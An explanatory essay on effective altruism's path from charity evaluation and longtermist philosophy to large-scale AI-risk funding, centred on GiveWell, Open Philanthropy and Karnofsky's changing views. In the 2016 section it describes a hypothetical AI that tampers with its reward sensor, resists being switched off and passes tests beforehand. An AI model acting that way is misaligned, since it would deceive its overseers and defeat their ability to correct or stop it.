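# How effective altruism spread from philanthropy into venture capital, crypto and AI policy

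## What is effective altruism, and how does it compare causes?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. It took shape between about 2007 and 2012, mostly in Oxford and the United States, among philosophers, students and a few people from finance who wanted to know which charities deserved their money. Its members have since worked on malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They treat these causes as competing uses of the same money and have a method for comparing them.

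### From a pond to a movement

The argument that effective altruists cite most often is much older than the movement. Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, wrote it in November 1971, while refugees were dying in East Bengal. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then argues that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death. Singer also offers a weaker version, which requires help only when the helper gives up nothing morally significant. He thinks that following even this version would fundamentally change how people in rich countries live.

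Most readers accept that they should save the drowning child in Singer's pond example. They are less ready to accept his claim that distance doesn't matter, so that a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on them as a neighbour's child. Singer also gives no weight to the number of other people who could help. Even if £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, a person's obligation stops at £5 only if everyone else actually pays, and they don't. On this argument, giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity. People still ask Singer about the pond so often that he compares it to fans demanding "Satisfaction" at every Rolling Stones concert, according to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026).

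Anyone whom Singer convinces still has to decide where to give. Eight friends in the finance industry faced this problem, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. They found little public information on what charities achieved, and private foundations refused to share theirs. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers in finance and started GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best it can find. Both were 26 and had given up six-figure incomes as hedge-fund analysts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (2007). GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* lists their former supervisor, Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of a major hedge fund, as one of GiveWell's major financial supporters.

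In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord did a similar calculation with his own salary. According to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so an academic who went on living like a student could fund cures for some 42,000 people over a career. In November 2009, Ord, Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their lifetime income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. By March 2022, more than 7,000 people had pledged over $2.5 billion (University of Oxford, 2022). Most of that is income that members have not yet earned. Giving What We Can's *Our history* puts their actual donations at a little over $307 million.

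MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice (the name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life). It later joined the summer 2015 class of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to Y Combinator's *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*. The two Oxford groups needed a shared legal body to hire staff. MacAskill writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that in early December 2011, seventeen people involved voted democratically to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They expected the public never to notice the name. But the movement had no good name for itself (one candidate in circulation was "super-hardcore do-gooder"), and it came to be called effective altruism.

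### Good done per extra dollar

GiveWell began by comparing charities. Comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where extra resources would do the most good is called cause prioritisation, and it needs a common unit. Karnofsky worked out three criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). In late 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula, which EA Forum's *ITN framework* writes out as three ratios:

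- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good comes from solving a given percentage of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that gets solved when resources grow by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, so it depends only on how much money is already there and is higher when there is less. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

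Here is the calculation for two imaginary causes. Every number in the table is invented.

| | River fever | Poisoned wells |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life lost each year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Importance: healthy years saved per 1% solved | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Present spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.1% |
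| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Healthy years saved by the extra $1 million** | **1,000** | **10,000** |

Although river fever is a problem ten times as large, the next million would still do ten times as much good if spent on the wells. If wells were ten times harder to clean up than the table assumes, the money would do equal good on either problem.

Spending on different problems can be very uneven. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets about a hundred times the research funding. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contrasts roughly $300 billion a year for global health with under $100 million for work against factory farming. Because these differences are so large, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale,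 where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores.

The formula has weaknesses. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that if the middle terms cancel, they are unnecessary, because only good done per dollar matters and one could estimate that directly. The formula also breaks for a problem nobody has worked on, since any effort is an infinite percentage increase. The essay's best point is that some problems pay off only when someone finishes solving them. Half a vaccine protects nobody, so there is no reason to think the early money did more than the late money. The essay also complains that people in the movement dismiss climate change by saying it isn't very neglected.

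The defence of this method is that the parts are easier to guess than the whole, and that crowding is informative because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in this way, but admits that narrow causes score better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" will beat "global health" because malaria is a promising part of it, so anyone who wants a particular cause to win has some room to define it narrowly.

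Coefficient Giving now gives significantly more weight to a problem's importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to its tractability, which it found hard to predict a few years ahead. This favours very large problems on which nobody can yet show much progress.

### Expected value and people not yet born

Many of those large problems may never happen, or may be impossible to solve. Effective altruists compare them with safer options using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as one with a 20% chance of saving 50. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* recommends a 50% chance of saving 100 people over the certainty of saving 10.

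80,000 Hours does not recommend treating money the same way. Good uses for money run out, so a donor's second $10 billion does less good than the first, and someone betting on that scale should be cautious. A stranger case is a bet with a 51% chance of making the world's whole future twice as valuable and a 49% chance of destroying the world. The expected value of taking the bet is 2% higher than that of declining it, but after ten such bets in a row, the chance that the world still exists is about 0.1%. 80,000 Hours would refuse the bet, though it concedes that the alternatives to expected value have paradoxes of their own.

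Expected value matters most in the argument for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue for the stronger claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from perhaps a century onwards.

They start from the idea that future people count. If a child's distance in miles makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why distance in years should. One objection is that people now alive have claims on us that merely possible people lack, because someone who never exists has not lost anything. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher who was at the same Oxford institute as Greaves, works on a view of this kind called the Asymmetry, which holds that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. On such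 a view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions of people who would then never exist add little or nothing to how bad it is.

The reply, in Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, is that even if there will be future people anyway, we can still affect how well they live, for instance by influencing the values of a superintelligent AI. That seems right, but it will not persuade someone who thinks we owe more to our contemporaries, as parents owe more to their own children. Greaves and MacAskill respond that when some actions do vastly more good than all others, require little sacrifice from us and violate no serious moral constraint, we should take one of them. A critic can answer that passing over someone who will die this year itself violates such a constraint.

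The next claim is that there may be very many future people. The most cautious estimate Greaves and MacAskill use is 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), which assumes 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Their main estimate is at least 10²⁴, because it allows for settlement in space and for conscious digital minds. The larger figure depends on very small probabilities. For example, a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, enough to outweigh everything known about the present. Greaves and MacAskill recognize this difficulty and also do their calculations with the cautious estimate. Even then, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

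The last step is that we can actually make such cuts, and so do more good than with the best present-day charity. Most effects of most actions become impossible to trace after a few decades, let alone measure. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world last. Extinction is permanent, and survival could go on for a very long time, so an action that tips the balance between them does not fade. This is why longtermists concentrate on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Against it they set these estimates of future lives gained, or their equivalent in value, per $100:

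| Spending on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the cautious estimate in the right-hand column, asteroid detection does much worse than bednets and pandemic prevention does slightly worse. Only AI does better, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" in its case. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 5% median in surveys they cite, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The 1% figure is a guess. AI would still tie with bednets if that figure were 4,000 times too high, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the error is that large.

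On these figures, spending the $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, while spending it on bednets would almost certainly save about 250,000 people, if bednets stayed as cheap. Philosophers call being willing to take such bets fanaticism, and Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill count it among the most pressing objections. They reply that theories that rule out all such bets also have implausible consequences, and that 1 in 100,000 may not be small enough to worry about, though their conclusion on this point is tentative.

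Philosophers still disagree about longtermism. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) argues that the thesis may hold for far fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. Thorstad later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics, with Greaves, who helped formulate the thesis, and Barrett.

### Why money and careers could change direction

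The rankings matter in practice because of cause neutrality, the commitment to support whichever cause does the most good. Without it, a person can accept all of this arithmetic and still give only to the local hospital. An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 and will consider any project, so a new cost-effectiveness estimate gives her a reason to move all of it. Few real donors are like her. They give to education because of an inspiring teacher, or to cancer research after a diagnosis in the family, and a new estimate gives them no reason to stop.

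Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, also makes it easier to switch causes. A trader who has funded malaria work for ten years can start funding AI research next month without retraining, while a doctor who has spent ten years on malaria cannot easily become an AI researcher. 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give heavily in its early years, though it warns against harmful careers even when the good done by the donations seems to outweigh the harm.

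From about 2015 it steered people towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy instead. The EA Forum history attributes the change partly to the arrival of very rich donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and later Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX. Because money now looked plentiful and skilled people scarce, the neglectedness argument, applied to jobs, favoured direct work.

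Some people in the movement did change causes, though less abruptly than a trader can redirect donations. In the movement's 2019 survey, 22% of respondents said that since joining they had switched from another cause to the long-term future or existential risk. The older causes still receive funding. Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's global health recommendations, then raised the figure to $1 billion.

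Much of the money in effective altruism's later history comes from company shares. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, hoping that gains from a few successes will cover losses from many failures. An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. A donor-advised fund is an account to which a donor irrevocably gives money or shares, which may be granted to charities later. Shares, like cash, can be moved between causes. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that any equity from its impact investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets.

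## How did artificial intelligence become a leading cause for the movement's donors?

People were raising money to protect humanity from AI several years before anyone called themselves an effective altruist. They had their own institutes, donors and websites, and began to mix with the charity evaluators only between about 2007 and 2012. The movement's largest donors took up the cause later. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell first heard the case for working on AI in 2007, published a long argument against funding its main advocates in 2012, and in 2016 made AI a priority for a billionaire couple's giving.

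### The people who worried about AI first

In 2000, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might seriously harm people or even wipe them out. Its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel.

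In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom came to similar worries through transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from disease, ageing and the limits of their own intelligence. He introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. "Astronomical Waste", a short essay he published in 2003, argued that because so many people could live in the future, a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Greaves and MacAskill drew much the same conclusion eighteen years later.

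Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, which had many more readers than his work on AI. A network of readers known as the rationalist community grew up around his forum, LessWrong. Its members liked explicit arguments and numerical probabilities, and cared little for politeness. Many of them adopted his worries about AI along with his advice on thinking.

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld met several people from this circle in 2007, the year they started GiveWell. Two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, pointed Karnofsky to Bostrom's essay and told him AI was an especially important risk to work on. The circle also picked up ideas from GiveWell. In 2010 LessWrong published an article urging readers to give generously and effectively, then held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Karnofsky believes the forum had rarely discussed the subject before.

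The overlap was greater in Oxford. Toby Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student, was already writing about existential risk when he co-founded the group's first American chapter in 2010.

### Did charity lead to AI, or was AI there all along?

Journalists have usually told the movement's history as one of drift, in which frugal people who bought bednets took their own calculations to an extreme, discovered Bostrom's work, and changed direction as money arrived from Silicon Valley. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, also calls longtermism "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism". William MacAskill has described a similar shift in his own views, writing in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left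 me cold".

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) rejects this history. Gleiberman, a doctoral student in Antwerp, spent four years reading what the movement published online, and the 4,836 documents behind the paper show that several founders were interested in existential risk from the beginning. Gleiberman argues that the movement talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits, and about AI and existential risk among its committed members. Beckstead, for example, appeared in the press as a campaigner against poverty while writing a winning essay on existential risk for a contest at Bostrom's institute. In 2012 MacAskill observed that new members tended to arrive worried about poverty or animals, and were then often convinced by the arguments for focusing on existential risk.

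The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) puts the order of events even more strongly in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, saying that longtermism came "before not after EA". Crary notes that Yudkowsky used "effective altruism" in a post in 2007, four years before the Oxford group chose its name, and that Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. The order matters to Crary because longtermism gives AI companies a moral excuse for the harm AI does now, which looks minor if building safe AGI is the most important philanthropic project.

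The dates count against the drift story as a history of ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that AI was a risk before GiveWell existed, so nobody had to discover the risk by refining estimates of what bednets achieve. The evidence that the founders used poverty as bait is weaker. Ord could work down the corridor from Bostrom and still sincerely want to cure blindness, and the original Giving What We Can pledge committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries. Gleiberman does not doubt anyone's sincerity. "Do the most good" is also loose enough to lead to either cause. A donor will end up funding bednets if they think nobody can steer the far future or, if they think a few researchers can, AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

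MacAskill's 2012 remark fits both accounts, since it shows that the leaders knew where many recruits would end up and that the recruits really changed their minds. Neither account explains very well why the money came when it did. Karnofsky had known these people and their arguments since 2007 and liked their company, but for about seven years he thought they were probably wrong.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

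A blog post by GiveWell (2010) set out Karnofsky's initial position that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and people were wrong to laugh it off, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. GiveWell (2011) then published an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. Tallinn hoped for safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought some of this work was "like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

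GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone who would care about it would see it there. He first reconstructs the Institute's argument, which starts from the premise that someone may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. The AGI will probably pursue some goal, and it will be so much more capable than people that they can't stop it from reshaping the world to suit that goal. The things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could be built to pursue. So unless someone works out beforehand how to give it a "Friendly" goal, it will in effect wipe out humanity.

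Karnofsky had three objections to this. In the first, he supposed that the Institute wrote a proof that its AGI was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the machine were switched on, because by the Institute's own reasoning a small mistake would be fatal, and nobody would have been able to test the theory first.

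Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who may ignore it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Nearly all software was a tool, so he expected AGI to be one too, and he thought the Institute was raising the danger by encouraging people to plan for agents. Some of its supporters replied that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that developers that reckless would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against them.

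His third objection was that the scenario was too specific. Narrower AI systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He gave over 90% odds that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements and few achievements for a group that thought itself unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told him the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, known as Pascal's Mugging, and pointed out that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

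He still called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a donor-advised fund until a better organisation came along. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, took the criticism well, saying the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

The complaints about the organisation look fair, even by its own director's account. The tool argument has held up badly, because AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves and are racing one another to do so, much as the Institute's supporters predicted.

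### Why he changed his mind

The three objections rested on what Karnofsky inferred from experts' silence. He reasoned that if the Institute were right about something so important, experts in computer science would surely have said so, and that since they had not, they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. He describes how he gave up this reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from September 2016.

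He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the questions. In January 2014 he and his staff began a brief investigation. By June he had guessed that so few people worked on the problem because of neglect rather than well-founded confidence.

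Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it put the Institute's old message more clearly. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that making an AI's values match ours was a real problem. None of the criticism Karnofsky saw used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

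As he learned more about the technology, he also came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might produce an effective agent more easily than an effective tool. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect, whereas he had imagined that a tool would show its reasoning.

Karnofsky's view of expertise changed the most. By 2015 he thought that no academic field covered the risks of advanced AI, so there were no experts whose silence could count as evidence. Bostrom and the staff of MIRI had thought about those risks the longest. Reading history also made Karnofsky less sure that good ideas need constant testing against results. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reasoned from simple premises to conclusions that shocked his contemporaries, and Karnofsky was struck by how many of those conclusions,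 such as equal rights for women, now look right.

The reception of *Superintelligence* is good evidence against Karnofsky's old theory, because the theory's prediction failed, but it is much weaker evidence that Bostrom was right. Karnofsky himself says the open letter that followed the 2015 conference was too broad to be a clear endorsement of the book. He had lost a reason to defer to others, so he relied more on his own judgement and that of the people around him. The example of Bentham is also weak evidence, since he is only one thinker and we remember him partly because later generations agreed with him.

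The people around him had changed too. He was sharing a house with Beckstead, a former employee of Bostrom's institute whom he had hired by 2016. He had also come to see effective altruists as the closest thing his organisation had to a peer group. He thought his social circle had played a role, "though a relatively minor one", but it is hard for anyone to judge such influence on themselves.

He took a different route from Bostrom, however. In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he says he is interested in global catastrophic risks in general, and resists separating them sharply from the risks that would end humanity. He also noticed that the staff he most respected at MIRI and in Oxford did not rely on minute probabilities, but thought they could argue for chances of 1% or 10%.

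### The 2016 case for AI as a priority

In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with AI risk. That August he joined a panel on AI at the movement's EA Global conference on Google's campus in California. Karnofsky briefly worried that he was too late, because AI risk might no longer be a neglected cause if the arguments that had persuaded him had also persuaded people like Musk. He and his colleagues looked into the institute's plan to fund researchers, decided to add money to it, and then surveyed the whole field.

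They concluded that there was plenty left to do. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for the year. He argued for it using the movement's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The importance of the cause depended on what Karnofsky called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this roughly as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at at least 10%. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Someone might misuse it to seize power, or it might pursue a goal that its designers had specified badly. His example was a system that learns by collecting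 rewards. If it became clever enough, it might tamper with the sensor that records the rewards and then resist being switched off. It could pass every test beforehand, because such tampering becomes possible only once the system is very capable and has access to the real world.

On neglectedness, he found many people working to make AI more powerful, but only a few organisations trying to reduce the risks, most of them linked to effective altruism. He knew of no other private funder of similar size concentrating on the problem. (Musk had by then turned most of his attention to OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company.)

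His biggest doubt had long been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and work done in 2016 could easily prove irrelevant. He now thought researchers had found technical problems worth studying immediately, and that even if their solutions came to nothing, funding the work would build a field of people who could do better later.

In the announcement, Karnofsky admits that he could not share all the information behind his 10% estimate, that preventing serious accidents might be easy, and that he and his advisers might be in an "echo chamber". To guard against that, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics. They spoke with 25, most of whom seemed broadly supportive. However, a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical declined, so the sample probably leans in his favour.

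He also thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, and that alarming the press could lead to regulation too early. His organisation later became a large funder of AI policy work.

### How one couple's foundation became Open Philanthropy

Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* inspired them, and they became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and began working with GiveWell to decide what to fund.

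GiveWell's existing method did not suit them well, because it recommended charities with proven, measurable results and there were few of those. In September 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs to look for unproven projects that might do far more good. The partners renamed this work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and in 2017 it became a separate organisation with Karnofsky as chief executive and Tuna as president. Karnofsky left in April 2024. In November 2025, under Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and reorganised into funds that other donors can join.

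### Giving like a venture capitalist

In April 2016, a month before the AI announcement, Open Philanthropy explained how it could justify grants that would probably fail. It judged them by expected value, so a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths was as good as one that was certain to prevent 500. It called this approach "hits-based giving", and at an Open Philanthropy event in New York in 2017, Karnofsky compared it to venture capital, saying that nine out of ten big bets could fail if the tenth went really well.

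Suppose a donor has $10 million. Ten of the safe grants would prevent 5,000 deaths. Ten long shots, each with a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths, would prevent 6,000 on average, but there is a 35% chance that all ten would fail. With fifty such long shots, the chance that all of them fail drops to about half of one percent. A large donor can therefore fund long shots with less risk of total failure than a small one can, provided that the grants succeed or fail independently.

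Open Philanthropy drew encouragement from earlier philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded crop research that helped start the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a single donor, funded the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists are even freer than investors to take such risks, since they don't have to make a profit or explain themselves to a wide public.

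The comparison with venture capital describes donors' attitude well, but AI grants differ from investments in several ways. A donor who pays to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the money helped, as *How many hits does hits based giving get* pointed out on the EA Forum in December 2016, whereas an investor finds out within some years which companies succeeded. A badly chosen grant can also make the problem worse, while an investor can lose only the money invested. Finally, AI safety grants are far from independent, because nearly all of them fail if advanced AI turns out to be harmless or impossible to make safe.

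The approach also meant giving up some ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy said it would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest. Many of its staff had friends in the movement, and Karnofsky thought that keeping friends out of its decisions would exclude some of the people whose advice he valued most. Staff were to disclose their relationships to whoever made the decision and look for the best opposing arguments. But in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, which made it harder for outsiders to check how well these measures were working.

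### How much money went to AI?

Open Philanthropy gave relatively little until 2016. Karnofsky told an Open Philanthropy event in San Francisco (2017) that donors gave over $100 million on its recommendation in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities. In 2024 the total for all causes was more than $650 million, and by June 2025 Open Philanthropy had directed over $4 billion in total.

Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk totaled $330 million by 2023, or about $40 million a year from 2016, according to Campos and Schiff. This made it the field's main funder. The total included $30 million for OpenAI, a grant that people in the field still argue about. Even if the AI total had doubled by mid-2025, it would have been only about a sixth of everything Open Philanthropy had given. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's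 recommendations for 2026, about three times what it spent on AI up to 2023.

So AI became a leading cause, though not the largest. These totals probably understate its importance to donors, because money for careers advice, conferences and student groups also steers people towards AI work. The $40 million a year had a large effect because the field had almost no other funding. Campos and Schiff credit it with training young researchers, supporting academics, keeping MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute going, and helping create new organisations.

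Nearly all AI safety funding depended on Moskovitz and Tuna. Musk, Tallinn and, briefly in 2022, the FTX Future Fund also gave, but less steadily. The couple's grantmaker has changed its priorities in other areas. It moved criminal justice reform into a separate organisation in 2021, dropped American macroeconomic policy the same year and dropped immigration policy in 2022. If it ever did the same with AI safety, many groups would have few other funders. Its new funds are meant to bring in more donors, and a few have joined, but mostly for causes other than AI. The Gates Foundation is a partner in a $100 million fund against lead poisoning, and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison is a partner in a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress.

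### What the members wanted

According to Gleiberman, the leading organisations began to endorse AI safety more openly around 2016 and 2017, and some members complained that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were imposing priorities that ordinary members did not share. Many of those who objected seem to have drifted away since 2018.

The movement's 2019 survey, which about 2,500 people completed, contains evidence for both sides. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, about 40% chose the long-term future and existential risk, more than chose any other. People more involved in the movement tended to favour this area more. That fits Gleiberman's picture of a core with different priorities from everyone else, although the same pattern would appear if people changed their minds as they heard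 more of the arguments. The respondents were self-selected, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

80,000 Hours has shifted further toward AI than its audience had in 2019. AI and other existential risks have topped its list of pressing problems since 2016. In 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might be only a few years away. The movement's best-known source of careers advice now puts most of its new effort into AGI rather than into helping people who want to work on malaria or factory farming.

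People who favour animal welfare object on practical grounds that their successes are visible. By the end of 2016, campaigns to get hens out of cages had received 12.5% of Open Philanthropy's grants outside GiveWell's charities. *How many hits does hits based giving get* suggested that these campaigns might already be a hit that could do more good per dollar than bednets if companies kept their promises. Nobody could make a comparable claim about AI safety.

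Singer has made the best-known objection on behalf of the global poor. He doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment in history. If we do, he argues, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to lead to a good outcome as almost anything else, and if we don't, it will have been worth doing anyway. His second point is hard to dispute, but in the first he assumes something Karnofsky denied in 2016. Karnofsky thought that a few million dollars spent on the right technical research could matter far more than the same money spent on schools.

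Karnofsky did not think this settled what everyone else should do. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he still calls giving to GiveWell's top charities "highly defensible" for people with little time to investigate, and he rejects the claim that doing so would be irrational for anyone who cares about future generations.

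## How do people and ideas move from the movement into AI work?

When Holden Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he hoped grants would build a field of researchers. That meant finding people, convincing them the danger was real, and getting them trained and hired when most academics thought the subject was fringe. The movement did much of this outside universities, through websites, fellowships and friendships.

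### A study of the field-builders

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, first noticed members of the movement at AI events when she was a graduate student at Berkeley. They were a tight-knit group outside the mainstream. When Sam Bankman-Fried began giving away crypto money through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, Ahmed wanted to know what such a well-placed group would do with it. She and four colleagues from Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, published their answer in *First Monday* in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

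They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The idea suits a group with no membership list, because someone can belong by reading the same forums and trusting the same kinds of evidence, without accepting the label "effective altruist". In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

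Ahmed describes the method in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began with the Future Fund, to see who did AI safety work, and with the 80,000 Hours job board. They then analysed four ways the community forms and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The team also began a companion study. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, says the study investigates how people work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values.

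### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

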